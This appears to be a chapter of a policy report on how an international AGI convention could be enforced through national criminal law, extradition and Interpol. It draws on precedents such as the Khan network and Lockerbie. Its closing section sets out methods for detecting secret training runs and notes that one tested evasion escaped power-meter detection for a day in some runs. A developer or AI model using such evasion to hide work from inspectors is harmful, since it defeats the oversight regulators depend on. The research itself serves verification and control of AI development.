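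The rules on electronic evidence are the more original part. Police often need data that a company holds in another country, and the company may delete it before a formal request for mutual legal assistance arrives. The convention lets a state party ask another to have the data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares that request. Each state party must keep a contact point open at all hours and give its police the power to search computers, order people to hand over data, and make anyone who understands a system explain how it works. That last power would be valuable in an AGI case because investigators could make little sense of a developer's training records without help from its engineers.

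### If an AI system broke into a network

Suppose a man in one member state tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network in another and lock its files. He commits at least three offences under the UN Cybercrime Convention: illegal access, interference with data and interference with a computer system. His use of an AI agent makes no legal difference. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the convention is technologically neutral and that using AI does not turn an act into a new kind of crime.

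A break-in that nobody ordered, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably fall outside the convention for lack of intent. Charging the company would not solve this, because Article 18 makes companies liable for taking part in the convention's offences, so somebody must first have committed one. The article on hacking tools would not help either. It covers programs designed or adapted mainly for hacking and intended for that use, and a general-purpose model meets neither condition.

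A country may go further than the convention in its own law. Australia could pass its proposed offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and still comply. Other members would not have to copy it, and Australia could not use the convention to demand an executive's extradition for that offence.

Once the UN Convention against Cybercrime is in force, it could help a country get evidence from abroad for a national AGI offence, even without an AGI convention. Its evidence rules cover any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, whether or not the treaty lists it as an offence. If Australia made unlicensed AGI training punishable by up to five years in prison, it could ask another state party to preserve a company's training logs, even if that state had no such offence. The other state could later refuse to hand over the logs because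 the conduct was legal there or because disclosure would harm its security. A state party can also reserve the right to refuse preservation in such cases.

Critics object to this feature. FIRE, an American free-speech group, points out in *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* that many countries punish speech with more than four years in prison, so a government could ask for help tracking down its critics. The requesting country can require secrecy, and a government could raise the sentence for a speech offence to bring it within the treaty. FIRE cites a Malaysian bill that sets prison terms of up to seven years for some deceptive computer-generated content. According to TRT World's *UN cybercrime treaty to be signed in Vietnam*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of companies including Microsoft and Meta, calls the convention a "surveillance treaty" and fears that it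 could criminalise people who test systems for weaknesses.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which led the negotiations, replies that the treaty protects human rights and promotes legitimate research. The text partly supports this. Article 6 rules out reading the treaty as permission to suppress free expression, and members may refuse help if they have substantial grounds to believe a request is meant to punish someone for political opinions. The offence on hacking tools does not cover authorised testing. Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, argues that the broad range of signatures in Hanoi shows that the concerns of Western and other sceptical governments have been eased.

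That argument is weaker than the one from the text, because a signature shows only that a government is satisfied, and governments are the ones gaining the powers. The safeguards on searches and surveillance also depend mainly on each country's domestic law. The refusal clauses protect a dissident well if the request goes to Norway, but offer little if it goes to a government that also imprisons dissidents. An AGI offence could be abused in the same way. A government might bring a charge of illegal AI work against a researcher who exposed its secret AI project, and ask other states for the researcher's emails.

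An AGI offence could go in a supplementary protocol. Governments have already submitted proposals for one, two of which cover AI. According to Anjum and Abdalla, China wants to criminalise the intentional use of AI to spread false information, and to make firms liable for providing technical support or payment services that they knew or should have known criminals were using. Russia's longer list includes the criminal use of AI. Unlike the anonymous answer of 2023, these are official positions. As Anjum and Abdalla describe them, both address the misuse of AI by criminals and would not ban building it.

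The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want restraint in adding new offences. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other treaties leave a real gap. An AGI offence would easily meet Britain's test, since no treaty deals with building AGI. It would fit less well with the EU's demand that new offences be narrow and specific to cyberspace, because a training run does not attack anyone's computer. In any case, the convention needs sixty parties before they can consider adopting a protocol, and it has three ratifications.

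### Criminal law under the weapons treaties

The weapons treaties are a closer match for AGI than the treaties on hijacking and hacking, which cover plainly harmful acts. The weapons treaties forbid people to make something, whether or not they ever use it.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, requires each of its 193 parties to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, including by passing penal laws. Those laws must also cover the country's citizens abroad. The treaty has separate inspections to check on governments and chemical plants.

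Japan's experience shows why a ban on making a weapon needs a criminal law to enforce it. Japan had no specific law against making sarin, a nerve gas, until April 1995, a month after the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released some on the Tokyo subway. By then the group had built a factory to make it. An AGI convention that bound only governments could leave a similar gap in the law for private developers.

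National laws vary even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined. By the early 2020s, about 120 of the parties had reported laws covering all the basic measures that the treaty's inspection body looks for. A national law can also be too broad. American prosecutors used the law that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a doorknob and other surfaces to hurt her husband's lover. The victim burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach an ordinary local assault. A vague AGI law aimed at rogue developers might similarly be used against a student who rented too many chips.

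In April 2004, the UN Security Council went further with Resolution 1540, which requires every country, whatever treaties it has signed, to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also control exports and secure dangerous materials. A committee collects reports on what governments have done, but the resolution sets no penalty for those that do nothing.

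A Security Council resolution on AGI modelled on Resolution 1540 would avoid years of ratification. It might appeal to the Council's permanent members, because Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of a state. Under the same definition, the United States and China could authorise their own companies to build AGI and require other states to stop unauthorised developers. Such a resolution would help against a cult or a criminal gang but would do nothing about the leading developers.

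### The Harvard Sussex draft

In the late 1990s, the leaders of the Harvard Sussex Program, the biologist Matthew Meselson and the chemist and lawyer Julian Perry Robinson, worked with international lawyers on a draft convention to close the gap between these duties and a full criminal treaty. The draft would make it an international crime to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons.

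The draft followed the hijacking model, including the duty to extradite or prosecute, and also applied to officials. A weapons scientist could be arrested on a trip abroad, and could not use as a defense that the work was legal at home or that a minister had ordered it. Of the existing proposals, this is the closest to what an AGI convention with criminal penalties would look like.

States never negotiated the draft. The British government showed interest in 2002, but the United States had rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention the year before, and in November 2001 President George W. Bush had called instead for strict national laws with strong extradition rules. Resolution 1540 then required every state to pass national laws, which made a new treaty look less urgent, even though the resolution contained no duty to extradite or prosecute and did not cover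 government programmes. Governments may also have disliked the idea of other countries arresting their officials, though they had little need to say so while the draft was only an academic text.

This is a discouraging precedent. Nearly every government had already renounced these weapons, so the draft would only have required them to punish what they had agreed was wrong, and it still had no sponsor. Governments have no such agreement about AGI, and several are funding the research.

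### The A. Q. Khan network

The best test of national prosecutions for spreading a dangerous technology is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium centrifuges from his employer in the Netherlands. He then helped Pakistan build its bomb, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His suppliers worked in Europe, South Africa, Dubai and Malaysia. In October 2003, American and allied officials seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network collapsed.

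| Defendant | Court | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands, 2005 | Illegal exports to Pakistan | 12 months, 8 of them suspended, and a fine |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa, 2007 | Nuclear and weapons-control offences | 18 years, suspended, with three years of house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa, 2008 | Nuclear and weapons-control offences | 13 years, suspended |
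| Gotthard Lerch | Germany, 2008 | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme | 5½ years |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | Breaking the law on war materials | 50 and 41 months |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | Breaking the law on war materials | 24 months, suspended |

These sentences are light for people who helped sell the means to make nuclear bombs. The Tinner brothers' prison terms roughly matched the time they had already spent in custody. Wisser and Geiges pleaded guilty and stayed out of prison.

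Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence the prosecution had withheld. The Tinners had secretly helped the CIA, and in 2007 the Swiss government ordered much of the evidence destroyed because the files included designs for nuclear weapons. An AGI trial could easily run into similar problems. The developer might have done secret work for an intelligence agency, and the main exhibit might be a model too dangerous to copy for the defence.

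Khan never faced trial in Pakistan. He confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many Pakistanis considered him a national hero, and the government refused to let foreign investigators question him. In 1983 a Dutch court had convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court quashed the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Courts punished his suppliers, usually mildly, but Khan lived in Islamabad until his death in 2021.

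Still, the prosecutions in South Africa and Germany showed that ordinary courts can handle highly technical weapons cases, and that selling components can be enough for a conviction. Prosecutors used export-control and weapons laws and did not need an international crime of nuclear proliferation. For AGI, this suggests targeting chips and the people who smuggle them. But the trials came after intelligence work and the seizure of a ship had already broken up the network.

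### Lockerbie and the refusal to hand over suspects

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. In November 1991, Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah, whom they accused of working for Libyan intelligence. Libya refused to hand them over.

Libya had a respectable legal argument. The Montreal Convention of 1971 covers sabotage of aircraft, including attempts and help from accomplices (UK government, *Montreal Conv for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, 1974). Article 7 gives states the same choice as the Hague Convention, and Libya chose to prosecute. Libyan law barred extraditing citizens, so a Libyan judge opened an investigation and asked Britain and the United States for their evidence. They refused because they believed that the Libyan state had ordered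 the bombing and was unlikely to convict its own agents.

The treaty contains no test of whether a prosecution is genuine, unlike the ICC's rule of complementarity. Britain and the United States went to the Security Council instead, which urged Libya to cooperate in January 1992 and imposed an air and arms embargo on 31 March. Libya had meanwhile asked the International Court of Justice to protect its rights under the convention. In April the court declined to order interim protection, since duties under the UN Charter, including the duty to carry out Security Council decisions, take priority over those under other treaties.

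The sanctions hurt Libya, and the Council tightened them in 1993, but Libya held out for another five years. It then agreed to let a Scottish court try the two men without a jury at a former air base in the Netherlands. Libya delivered them in April 1999. In January 2001 the judges convicted al-Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials in 2003 and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim. Some relatives and lawyers still doubt al-Megrahi's conviction, although Scottish judges upheld it again in 2021, nine years after he died.

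A state that refuses to surrender suspects can sometimes be made to change its mind. But Libya surrendered its suspects more than seven years after they were charged, and it was a small country with few allies and an economy that depended on selling oil. The Security Council could agree on sanctions because none of its permanent members had a strong reason to protect the suspects. The United States or China could veto a similar resolution about its own AI developers. Holding the trial in a neutral country is the part most worth copying. It might reassure a government that distrusted the prosecuting country's juries or wanted to keep control over who saw its companies' secrets.

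### Where an AGI convention would be weakest

National enforcement has to work in nearly every country that could host a developer. Hijackers need somewhere to land, and such places became scarcer after 1970. But a developer with power and chips could operate from a country that has not joined the convention and serve customers everywhere else over the internet. The convention could make such a haven less attractive by obliging its members to withhold chips from it, which would do more than an arrest warrant for someone who has no reason to travel.

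Countries that join the same treaty may not adopt similar laws either. The first three states to ratify the cybercrime convention all limited how it applies to them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Qatar does not accept the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Azerbaijan will punish illegal access only if the intruder got past security measures and wanted data or had some other dishonest purpose. Viet Nam will use the treaty for extradition only with countries that do the same. If an AGI convention allowed reservations like these, each country might set a different computing limit. The convention's drafters could prohibit reservations to the definition of the crime, though fewer governments might then ratify.

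Those differences matter because of dual criminality, the rule that conduct must usually be a crime in both countries before one will extradite a suspect to the other. If one country requires a licence above 10^25 operations and another only above 10^26, an unlicensed run between the two limits is a crime only in the first, so the second will probably refuse extradition. The crime usually doesn't need to have the same name in both countries, which helps when the laws differ only in wording.

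When conduct is not a crime in both countries, prosecutors sometimes charge a more ordinary crime that is. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because American prosecutors accused her of deceiving a bank about business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions that Canada did not share, but a Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the alleged conduct amounted to fraud in both countries. An AGI prosecutor could likewise charge a developer with lying to investors or a regulator, but that charge would not fit a developer who trained a forbidden model openly.

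Meng's case is also a warning to any small country that carries out its treaty duties. China detained two Canadians within days of her arrest. It denied that the detentions were connected to her case, but released them in September 2021, just after she reached a deal with American prosecutors and flew home. A government asked to arrest the head of a leading AI laboratory would consider the risk of similar detentions.

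The most serious weakness would probably be states' reluctance to prosecute their own companies. In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms company, had paid bribes to win Saudi contracts, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. Britain had joined the OECD's anti-bribery convention, which bars prosecutors from considering national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the company. The House of Lords nevertheless ruled in 2008 that the office's director had acted lawfully, given the threat to British lives. A government with a leading AI company could make a national security argument at least as easily, and a treaty clause is unlikely to prevent it from doing so.

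American prosecutors pursued BAE separately, and in 2010 the company pleaded guilty to misleading the American government and paid a $400 million fine. An AGI convention could encourage separate prosecutions like this by giving jurisdiction to every country where a model does harm, so that the home government could not end the case alone. This would work best against companies with foreign offices and customers, since a court can fine them or seize their property without arresting anyone.

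## What could Interpol lawfully do?

Interpol could help national police find a person charged with an AGI offence, provided a country had made the conduct a crime and the case was not mainly political or military. It could not itself inspect a data centre, seize chips or arrest anyone. A UN convention could not give Interpol those powers without the consent of Interpol's members.

Interpol's constitution limits what it can lawfully do. Under Article 2, it promotes mutual assistance between criminal police forces, within the limits of each country's laws and in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It deals with "ordinary law crimes", such as murder, fraud and trafficking. Article 3 bars it from political, military, religious and racial matters, and this ban is the harder obstacle for an AGI case.

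### How Interpol applies Article 3

Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024) uses anonymised cases to explain how the organisation has decided past requests. Interpol normally refuses to help with pure offences, which harm only the state. Treason and espionage are pure political offences, and desertion is a pure military one. A relative offence also contains an ordinary crime, so staff assess which element predominates. If someone bombs a religious site and kills civilians, for example, the killing outweighs the political or religious motive.

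The staff consider seven factors: the nature of the offence, the status of the suspect, who is asking, what other countries or international bodies say, duties under international law, the effect on Interpol's neutrality, and the general context. They do not weigh the evidence or decide whether the suspect is guilty.

In a recent case, a Bosnian court wanted Milorad Dodik, a Bosnian Serb leader, for allegedly attacking the constitutional order. Serbia protested, and its interior minister's office then announced that Interpol had found Bosnia's request incompatible with Article 3, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL and Politically Motivated Red Notices* (2026).

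Interpol's members can change how they interpret Article 3 without amending it. Until 1994, the organisation regarded genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes as outside its remit. That year its General Assembly approved cooperation with the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and Interpol has helped with cases involving these crimes since. The members could pass a similar resolution about an AGI offence.

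### An engineer charged with unlicensed training

Suppose a country charges an engineer at a private company with training a model without a licence, and the engineer goes abroad. Interpol's past decisions conflict on whether it could lawfully help in such a case.

Interpol once refused Red Notices for people who had run non-governmental organisations without a licence, partly because it considered the offences administrative. Its data rules exclude most breaches of administrative regulations from Red Notices. If a suspect is awaiting trial, the rules also require that the offence carry a maximum penalty of at least two years in prison. Interpol would therefore probably not help if the convention treated unlicensed training as an administrative offence.

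On the other hand, Interpol usually accepts requests about people who export dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, without a licence. It says this is because states have agreed to control this trade, through instruments such as Security Council Resolution 1540. The export cases seem the better comparison for AGI, since they concern dangerous technology, while the refusal over the unlicensed organisations also rested on freedom of association. But states have made no such agreement about AGI, so a request based on one country's AGI law would be doubtful today. A widely ratified convention would make such a request much stronger, even if the convention never mentioned Interpol.

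The prosecuting government's own public statements could still cost it a Red Notice. Interpol accepted a request in one export case, even though officials had warned about sensitive technology reaching their country's adversaries, because they had not directly accused the importing state. It refused a request in another case after officials publicly claimed that the exporter was acting to benefit the importing state. A government might therefore lose the Red Notice if its justice minister announced that a rival government was behind a secret training run.

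### The head of a state laboratory

If the suspect runs a government laboratory, Interpol would also ask whether they are still in office, whether they acted in an official capacity and whether their government objects. All three would probably be true, and each would count against the request. Interpol turned down a request about a former defence minister because he had ordered the military operation in question as part of his job.

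The best precedent for the prosecutor is a wildlife smuggling case. A country sought five foreigners through INTERPOL on charges of smuggling protected animals, and one of them was a senior official in another country's agriculture ministry. That country had already protested over the arrest of another of its officials. INTERPOL accepted the request anyway, because the charges rested on a widely ratified treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), and the official's position had increased the effect of his actions.

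An AGI convention could provide the same neutral basis. However, Interpol also thought the wildlife dispute was unlikely to cause a major political crisis, whereas trying to arrest the head of a national AI laboratory probably would cause one. A case about a dual-use export is closer on this point. Interpol refused to help after the suspect had exchanged emails with someone at the importing country's atomic energy agency. A request about the laboratory head would therefore probably fail while the government supported the project, unless the request came from an international tribunal, which Interpol usually considers neutral.

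### A military AGI programme

Interpol would almost certainly refuse a request about the director of a military AGI programme. The suspect would be a serving official carrying out defence policy, and acting on the request would mean siding with one member against another's armed forces. Interpol has refused a request about a procurement network because officials had linked the case to another country's nuclear programme and the regional balance of power.

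Interpol makes an exception for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but it is limited. Under a procedure its members adopted in 2010, Interpol does not record one country's request about another country's citizen for such a crime if the suspect's country protests. If the drafters made the AGI offence a core international crime and Interpol applied this procedure to it, the developer's home government could block another country's request by protesting. For a transnational crime, a protest is only one of seven factors Interpol considers. This is a practical reason to prefer the transnational model, at least for requests from national police.

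The ban can also apply when staff steal from a military programme. When a member of a military unit took encryption keys and tried to sell them abroad, Interpol treated this as a purely political offence, although he wanted money. It might classify the offence the same way if an engineer stole a military model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) and offered them to another state. The chapters with these rules on state security and military cases date from 2013, long before anyone had to decide whether selling a powerful AI model was mainly espionage or mainly theft.

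### The tools it could offer

Interpol's notices go to police in every member country. Apart from the notices for missing people and unidentified bodies, most of them could have some use in an AGI case:

| Notice | Purpose | Possible AGI use |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Find and provisionally arrest a suspect | An executive who fled after ordering an illegal training run |
| Blue | Locate, identify or learn about a person of interest | An engineer who might be a witness |
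| Green | Warn about a person's criminal activities | A repeat smuggler of restricted chips |
| Orange | Warn of a serious and imminent danger | A stolen model that criminals plan to use in an attack |
| Purple | Share information about criminal methods | A new way of disguising chip shipments |
| Silver, on trial | Trace criminal assets | Profits from an unlicensed model |

A country could use Orange and Purple Notices before it had identified a suspect, because neither is a request for an arrest. The notices would still have to comply with Article 3.

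Interpol's databases could help border officers catch a suspect travelling on a stolen passport, but none of them would show whether a server contained a forbidden model. Interpol's analysts can also combine reports from several countries to find links between suspects. In enforcing an AGI convention, this would be most useful against chip smuggling, which leaves shipping and payment records.

INTERPOL also coordinates simultaneous operations by national forces. It announced 201 arrests in a cybercrime operation in the Middle East and North Africa in May 2026. Over six months in 2025, police from 17 countries pursued 184 fugitives and arrested 85, according to The Guild's *INTERPOL captures 85 wanted fugitives across Europe, Latin America*. The suspects were wanted for murder, drug trafficking and similar offences, which every participating force already knew how to investigate.

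Interpol is small for an organisation with so many members. Its General Secretariat has around 1,000 staff, some on loan from national police, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. The same page gives an undated budget of €142 million, so the figure is only a rough guide. If Interpol had to help investigate large training runs, it would need to hire specialists or borrow them from governments and companies.

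Interpol's current work on AI, including the guidance and training it offers with UNICRI, concerns how police and criminals use the technology. Baltic News' *INTERPOL report warns of increasingly sophisticated global financial fraud threat* describes romance and investment scams that include sexual blackmail, often using scripts and AI-generated content. Interpol gains little experience from this work in judging whether a laboratory is building an AI system that is too dangerous.

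### From a request to an arrest

Once a court has issued a warrant, the country's National Central Bureau sends Interpol the suspect's details, a summary of the facts, the charge and the maximum penalty. In the engineer's case, the summary would need to explain, in terms a police officer could understand, why the training run was a serious crime.

Lawyers, police officers and operational specialists on the Notices and Diffusions Task Force then check the request against Interpol's rules, according to INTERPOL's *About Notices*. They may ask for more information, refuse the notice or publish it. Most notices are visible only to police, so if this one is approved, the engineer may learn about it from a border guard.

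National law determines what happens at the border. Since 2020, British police have been able to arrest someone without a British warrant if the request concerns a serious crime and comes from one of a few trusted countries, such as the United States, Canada or Australia. For requests from other countries, they normally need a warrant. In every case, the requesting country must still apply for extradition, even if Interpol has published a Red Notice.

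A country that wants a quicker or narrower search can send a diffusion, which goes directly from its bureau to the countries it chooses. Diffusions must follow the same rules as notices. Police can also send an ordinary message, which Interpol does not automatically record in its databases. A country could use one to ask a trusted partner whether the engineer had arrived, without alerting 195 other governments.

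### What a treaty could add

The UN conventions on organised crime, corruption and cybercrime let countries send urgent requests for mutual legal assistance through Interpol, "if possible" and if the countries concerned agree. The cybercrime convention also lets countries use Interpol's round-the-clock network of police contacts. These clauses give countries a faster route for requests but do not require Interpol to investigate anything.

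An AGI convention could go further and require each state party to treat a Red Notice for an AGI offence as a valid request for provisional arrest. This would change what national police must do in countries where a notice has little force today. Such a clause would raise constitutional problems in the United States, and other governments might accept it only for requests from countries whose courts they trust.

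#### Agreements with the UN and the ICC

Interpol has had cooperation agreements with the UN since 1997 and with the International Criminal Court since 2004. The 2004 agreement lets the court request Red Notices. When Interpol's members approved it, they recognised that the crimes then under the court's jurisdiction fell within Interpol's aims. If states added an AGI offence to the Rome Statute, Interpol might apply the same reasoning to that offence, but the 71 Interpol members that have not joined the court could object.

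Interpol's arrangement with the Security Council goes further. In 2005 the Council asked for closer cooperation on sanctions against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and Interpol's General Assembly agreed to create a special notice, as Surf Wiki recounts. Interpol uses the notice to alert police that a person or organisation is under UN sanctions, such as a travel ban or an asset freeze. Interpol considers that these sanctions reflect an international consensus, so they do not normally raise a problem under Article 3.

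A special notice could therefore name an AI company as well as its chief executive, even if neither had been charged with a crime. But the UN Security Council would first have to impose sanctions on them, which any permanent member could veto.

#### The wildlife consortium

The closest model for a continuing Interpol role is the International Consortium on Combating Wildlife Crime, which Interpol and the secretariat of CITES formed in 2010 with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the World Bank and the World Customs Organization. CITES requires its parties to penalise illegal trade in protected species, and the consortium helps national officers enforce the resulting laws, although the treaty does not mention Interpol.

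Each partner has a different job. The CITES secretariat knows the permit system, customs officers inspect cargo, police investigate the smugglers, and the World Bank helps trace their money. In late 2024, officers from 138 countries and regions took part in a joint operation. They made 365 arrests, seized nearly 20,000 live animals, and identified six international trafficking networks.

Those results show that a treaty can get thousands of officers working together without a new police force. But the UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2024 that two decades of effort had not substantially reduced wildlife trafficking overall, although the poaching of elephants and rhinos had declined.

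An AGI consortium could bring Interpol together with customs authorities, chip-export regulators and whatever body issued training licences. It would probably be most effective against smuggled hardware, because customs officers can open a crate of chips and check its permit, whereas a copied model can cross a border without passing through customs.

#### Whether the UN can give Interpol orders

A UN convention cannot by itself impose duties on Interpol, because a treaty binds an organisation, like a state, only with its consent. Article 41 of Interpol's constitution allows the organisation to take on duties under an international convention, but only with its General Assembly's approval and within its existing field of work.

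The UN Charter requires governments to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. The Council could therefore require governments to support a measure inside Interpol, but Interpol would still have to adopt it.

Interpol could approve databases, notices or joint operations by an ordinary decision. Giving its agents the power to enter a data centre would require amending its constitution, which takes the votes of two-thirds of all members, currently 131 of 196. Each country would also have to change its own law to admit the agents. An AGI convention could require its parties to vote for the amendment, but countries outside the convention would vote too. If "empower" in the 2023 proposal meant creating an international police force, the proposal's supporters would have to negotiate the treaty and then win this vote.

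### Misuse of notices

Some governments use Interpol to pursue critics abroad. They describe a dissident as a fraudster or terrorist, and the police who receive the notice may have no reason to doubt this. In a draft resolution, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE (2017), complained that some member states had abused Red Notices in this way.

The scale of the abuse is hard to measure. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on Paper* reports that Freedom House, an American group that tracks political rights, recorded 11 incidents in 2025 in which governments used Red Notices or diffusions for repression. It named Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan. *Interpol Alert* (2026), by the law firm Peters & Peters, cautions that the figure covers only documented cases. It leaves out, for example, unpublished diffusions and people who were never arrested but have trouble travelling or using a bank.

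Interpol's own figures describe its workload and how often it catches a problem:

- It published 15,548 Red Notices in 2024 and 19,568 in 2025, according to Grossman Young's *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects Raises Questions*.
- In 2024 it refused or cancelled 2,462 Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled INTERPOL notices and diffusions in 2024* attributes 194 of these to Article 3, 111 to human rights concerns under Article 2, and 2,157 to other reasons.
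- The total for 2023 was 1,598, according to Red Notice Monitor.

The 54% increase could mean more abuse, stricter checks or both. Only about 8% of the rejections in 2024 were for breaking Article 3, but that figure does not include political cases that governments disguised well.

Leaked files have since shown about 86,000 active Red Notices, fewer than a tenth of them public, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*. Russia had the most in September 2024, with 4,817. The BBC also found that in 2025 Interpol quietly dropped some of its measures to stop Russia abusing the system, and that some countries were using Interpol's messages to trace people without requesting a notice that Interpol might check.

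Jürgen Stock, then Interpol's secretary general, had rejected this kind of criticism two years before. In *We should set the record straight on Interpol and its Red Notice system*, Stock (2023) wrote that anyone who doubted the organisation's diligence was deliberately ignoring the facts. The number of refusals partly supports him, since it shows that staff do turn governments down. But JURIST also reports that in 2024 Interpol's review commission removed at least 322 notices that had passed the first check.

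#### The remedies

A person who finds out about a notice can apply to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, which is independent of the staff who publish notices. According to JD Supra's *Lyon, France*, the commission should decide requests to see data within four months of accepting them, and requests to correct or delete data within nine. It has often missed those deadlines. The International Bar Association's *2024 INTERPOL Repository of Practice* points out that the commission has to protect individual rights although it is neither a court nor an investigative body.

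Interpol has made several reforms. It set up the task force in 2016 and gave the commission stronger powers in 2017, including the power to make binding decisions. It also adopted a policy that normally prevents a government from using a Red Notice against a refugee who fled from that government. The 2024 guidance explained for the first time how staff apply the human rights part of Article 2.

*INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (2026), however, describes later amendments to the commission's statute as controversial. One ties the commission's power over people's requests to information that Interpol processes for specified police purposes. Interpol has also become less transparent, because its recent annual reports contain less detail about notices than earlier ones, according to Red Notice Monitor's *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly Closes with Vital Election Outcome*.

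Deleting a notice does not always free the person. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, in July 2021 on a Red Notice China had requested on terrorism charges. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but Morocco held him until February 2025. The notice had alerted Morocco to him, and his case was then between Morocco and China.

#### The detention of Meng Hongwei

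In September 2018, Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, disappeared on a visit to China, where he was also a vice-minister of public security. His wife reported him missing to the French police. On 7 October China announced that it was investigating him. Interpol received his resignation the same day and accepted it without being able to speak to him. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. His wife says the case was political.

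The president chairs Interpol's meetings and does not decide individual notices, so the case is weak evidence about whether China could influence notices. But it shows how little Interpol can do when a powerful member detains even its most senior elected official, and staff would have reason to consider that before approving a notice for the head of a Chinese or American AI laboratory.

#### What misuse would mean for AI researchers

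A government that wanted to punish a researcher for exposing its secret AI project could also ask for a Red Notice. If it accused the researcher of disclosing state secrets, Interpol would probably refuse to help, because it regards that as a political offence. But the government could instead charge the researcher with training a forbidden model or hiding records from an inspector. Those charges would sound like ordinary crimes, and the convention would help the government get past Article 3 just as it would help an honest prosecutor.

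The task force would struggle to spot the trick. It does not weigh evidence, and its lawyers and police officers could not tell from a short summary whether someone had used 10^26 operations. Even a mistaken notice could damage a researcher's career before the commission decided the case. The people most at risk would be those who had left a country with a secret programme, and some of them might be the best witnesses against it.

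The convention could reduce the risk by requiring an independent technical body to confirm evidence of an illegal training run before a state sends a request to Interpol. States parties could also agree not to use the offence against anyone for telling the public or an inspector about a danger. Interpol could adopt the same rules for its notices, but a government could still avoid the check by sending a private message to a friendly police force.

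## How would a case run from detection to trial?

The following case is fictional. An AGI convention has been in force for a few years. It requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations, provides for inspections of large data centres, and obliges its parties to extradite or prosecute offenders. An AI company from a country that has not joined (the home state) rents 100,000 chips in a country that has (the host state). The company tells the data centre's owner that it will use the chips to answer customers' queries with an existing model, but instead trains a new model for 60 days without a licence. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run passes the licensing threshold after 29 days and ends at about 2 × 10^26 operations. Months later, the company's chief scientist flies to a conference and changes planes in another member country (the transit state).

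### Who would notice

The host state's regulator would already know about the site, because 100,000 chips are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal sites of about 10 megawatts or more. A 10-megawatt site can power 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Sales records also help. The paper cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them.

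Neither source would reveal the offence, since the owner of the chips has a right to them and the records don't show what a tenant runs. The owner's customer data would be more useful, because the contract and bills name the tenant and show how many chips it rented and for how long. A clerk could then calculate that the tenant could have passed the limit within a month. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make cloud companies check who their customers are, while seven would use on-site inspectors.

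A power meter might reveal the training while it was happening. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering queries usually produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most successful evasion tested escaped notice for a full day in 13% of runs, but in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model.

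Those results come from simulated power readings, and the researchers do not yet have the hardware for a planned test on real ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of a real Nvidia H200 chip 930 times and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. But they used a fast probe on one chip, and a meter outside the building would pick up a much blurrier signal.

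People would probably be the first to notice a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists who would know about secret work in a known data centre: the researchers who do it, the managers who order it, anyone who tampers with the monitoring, and the staff who run the site. In the fictional case, the company's researchers live in the home state, where the convention doesn't protect them, so a technician who works for the data centre's owner is more likely to inform. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding only tips that someone can confirm independently, because money also encourages false accusations.

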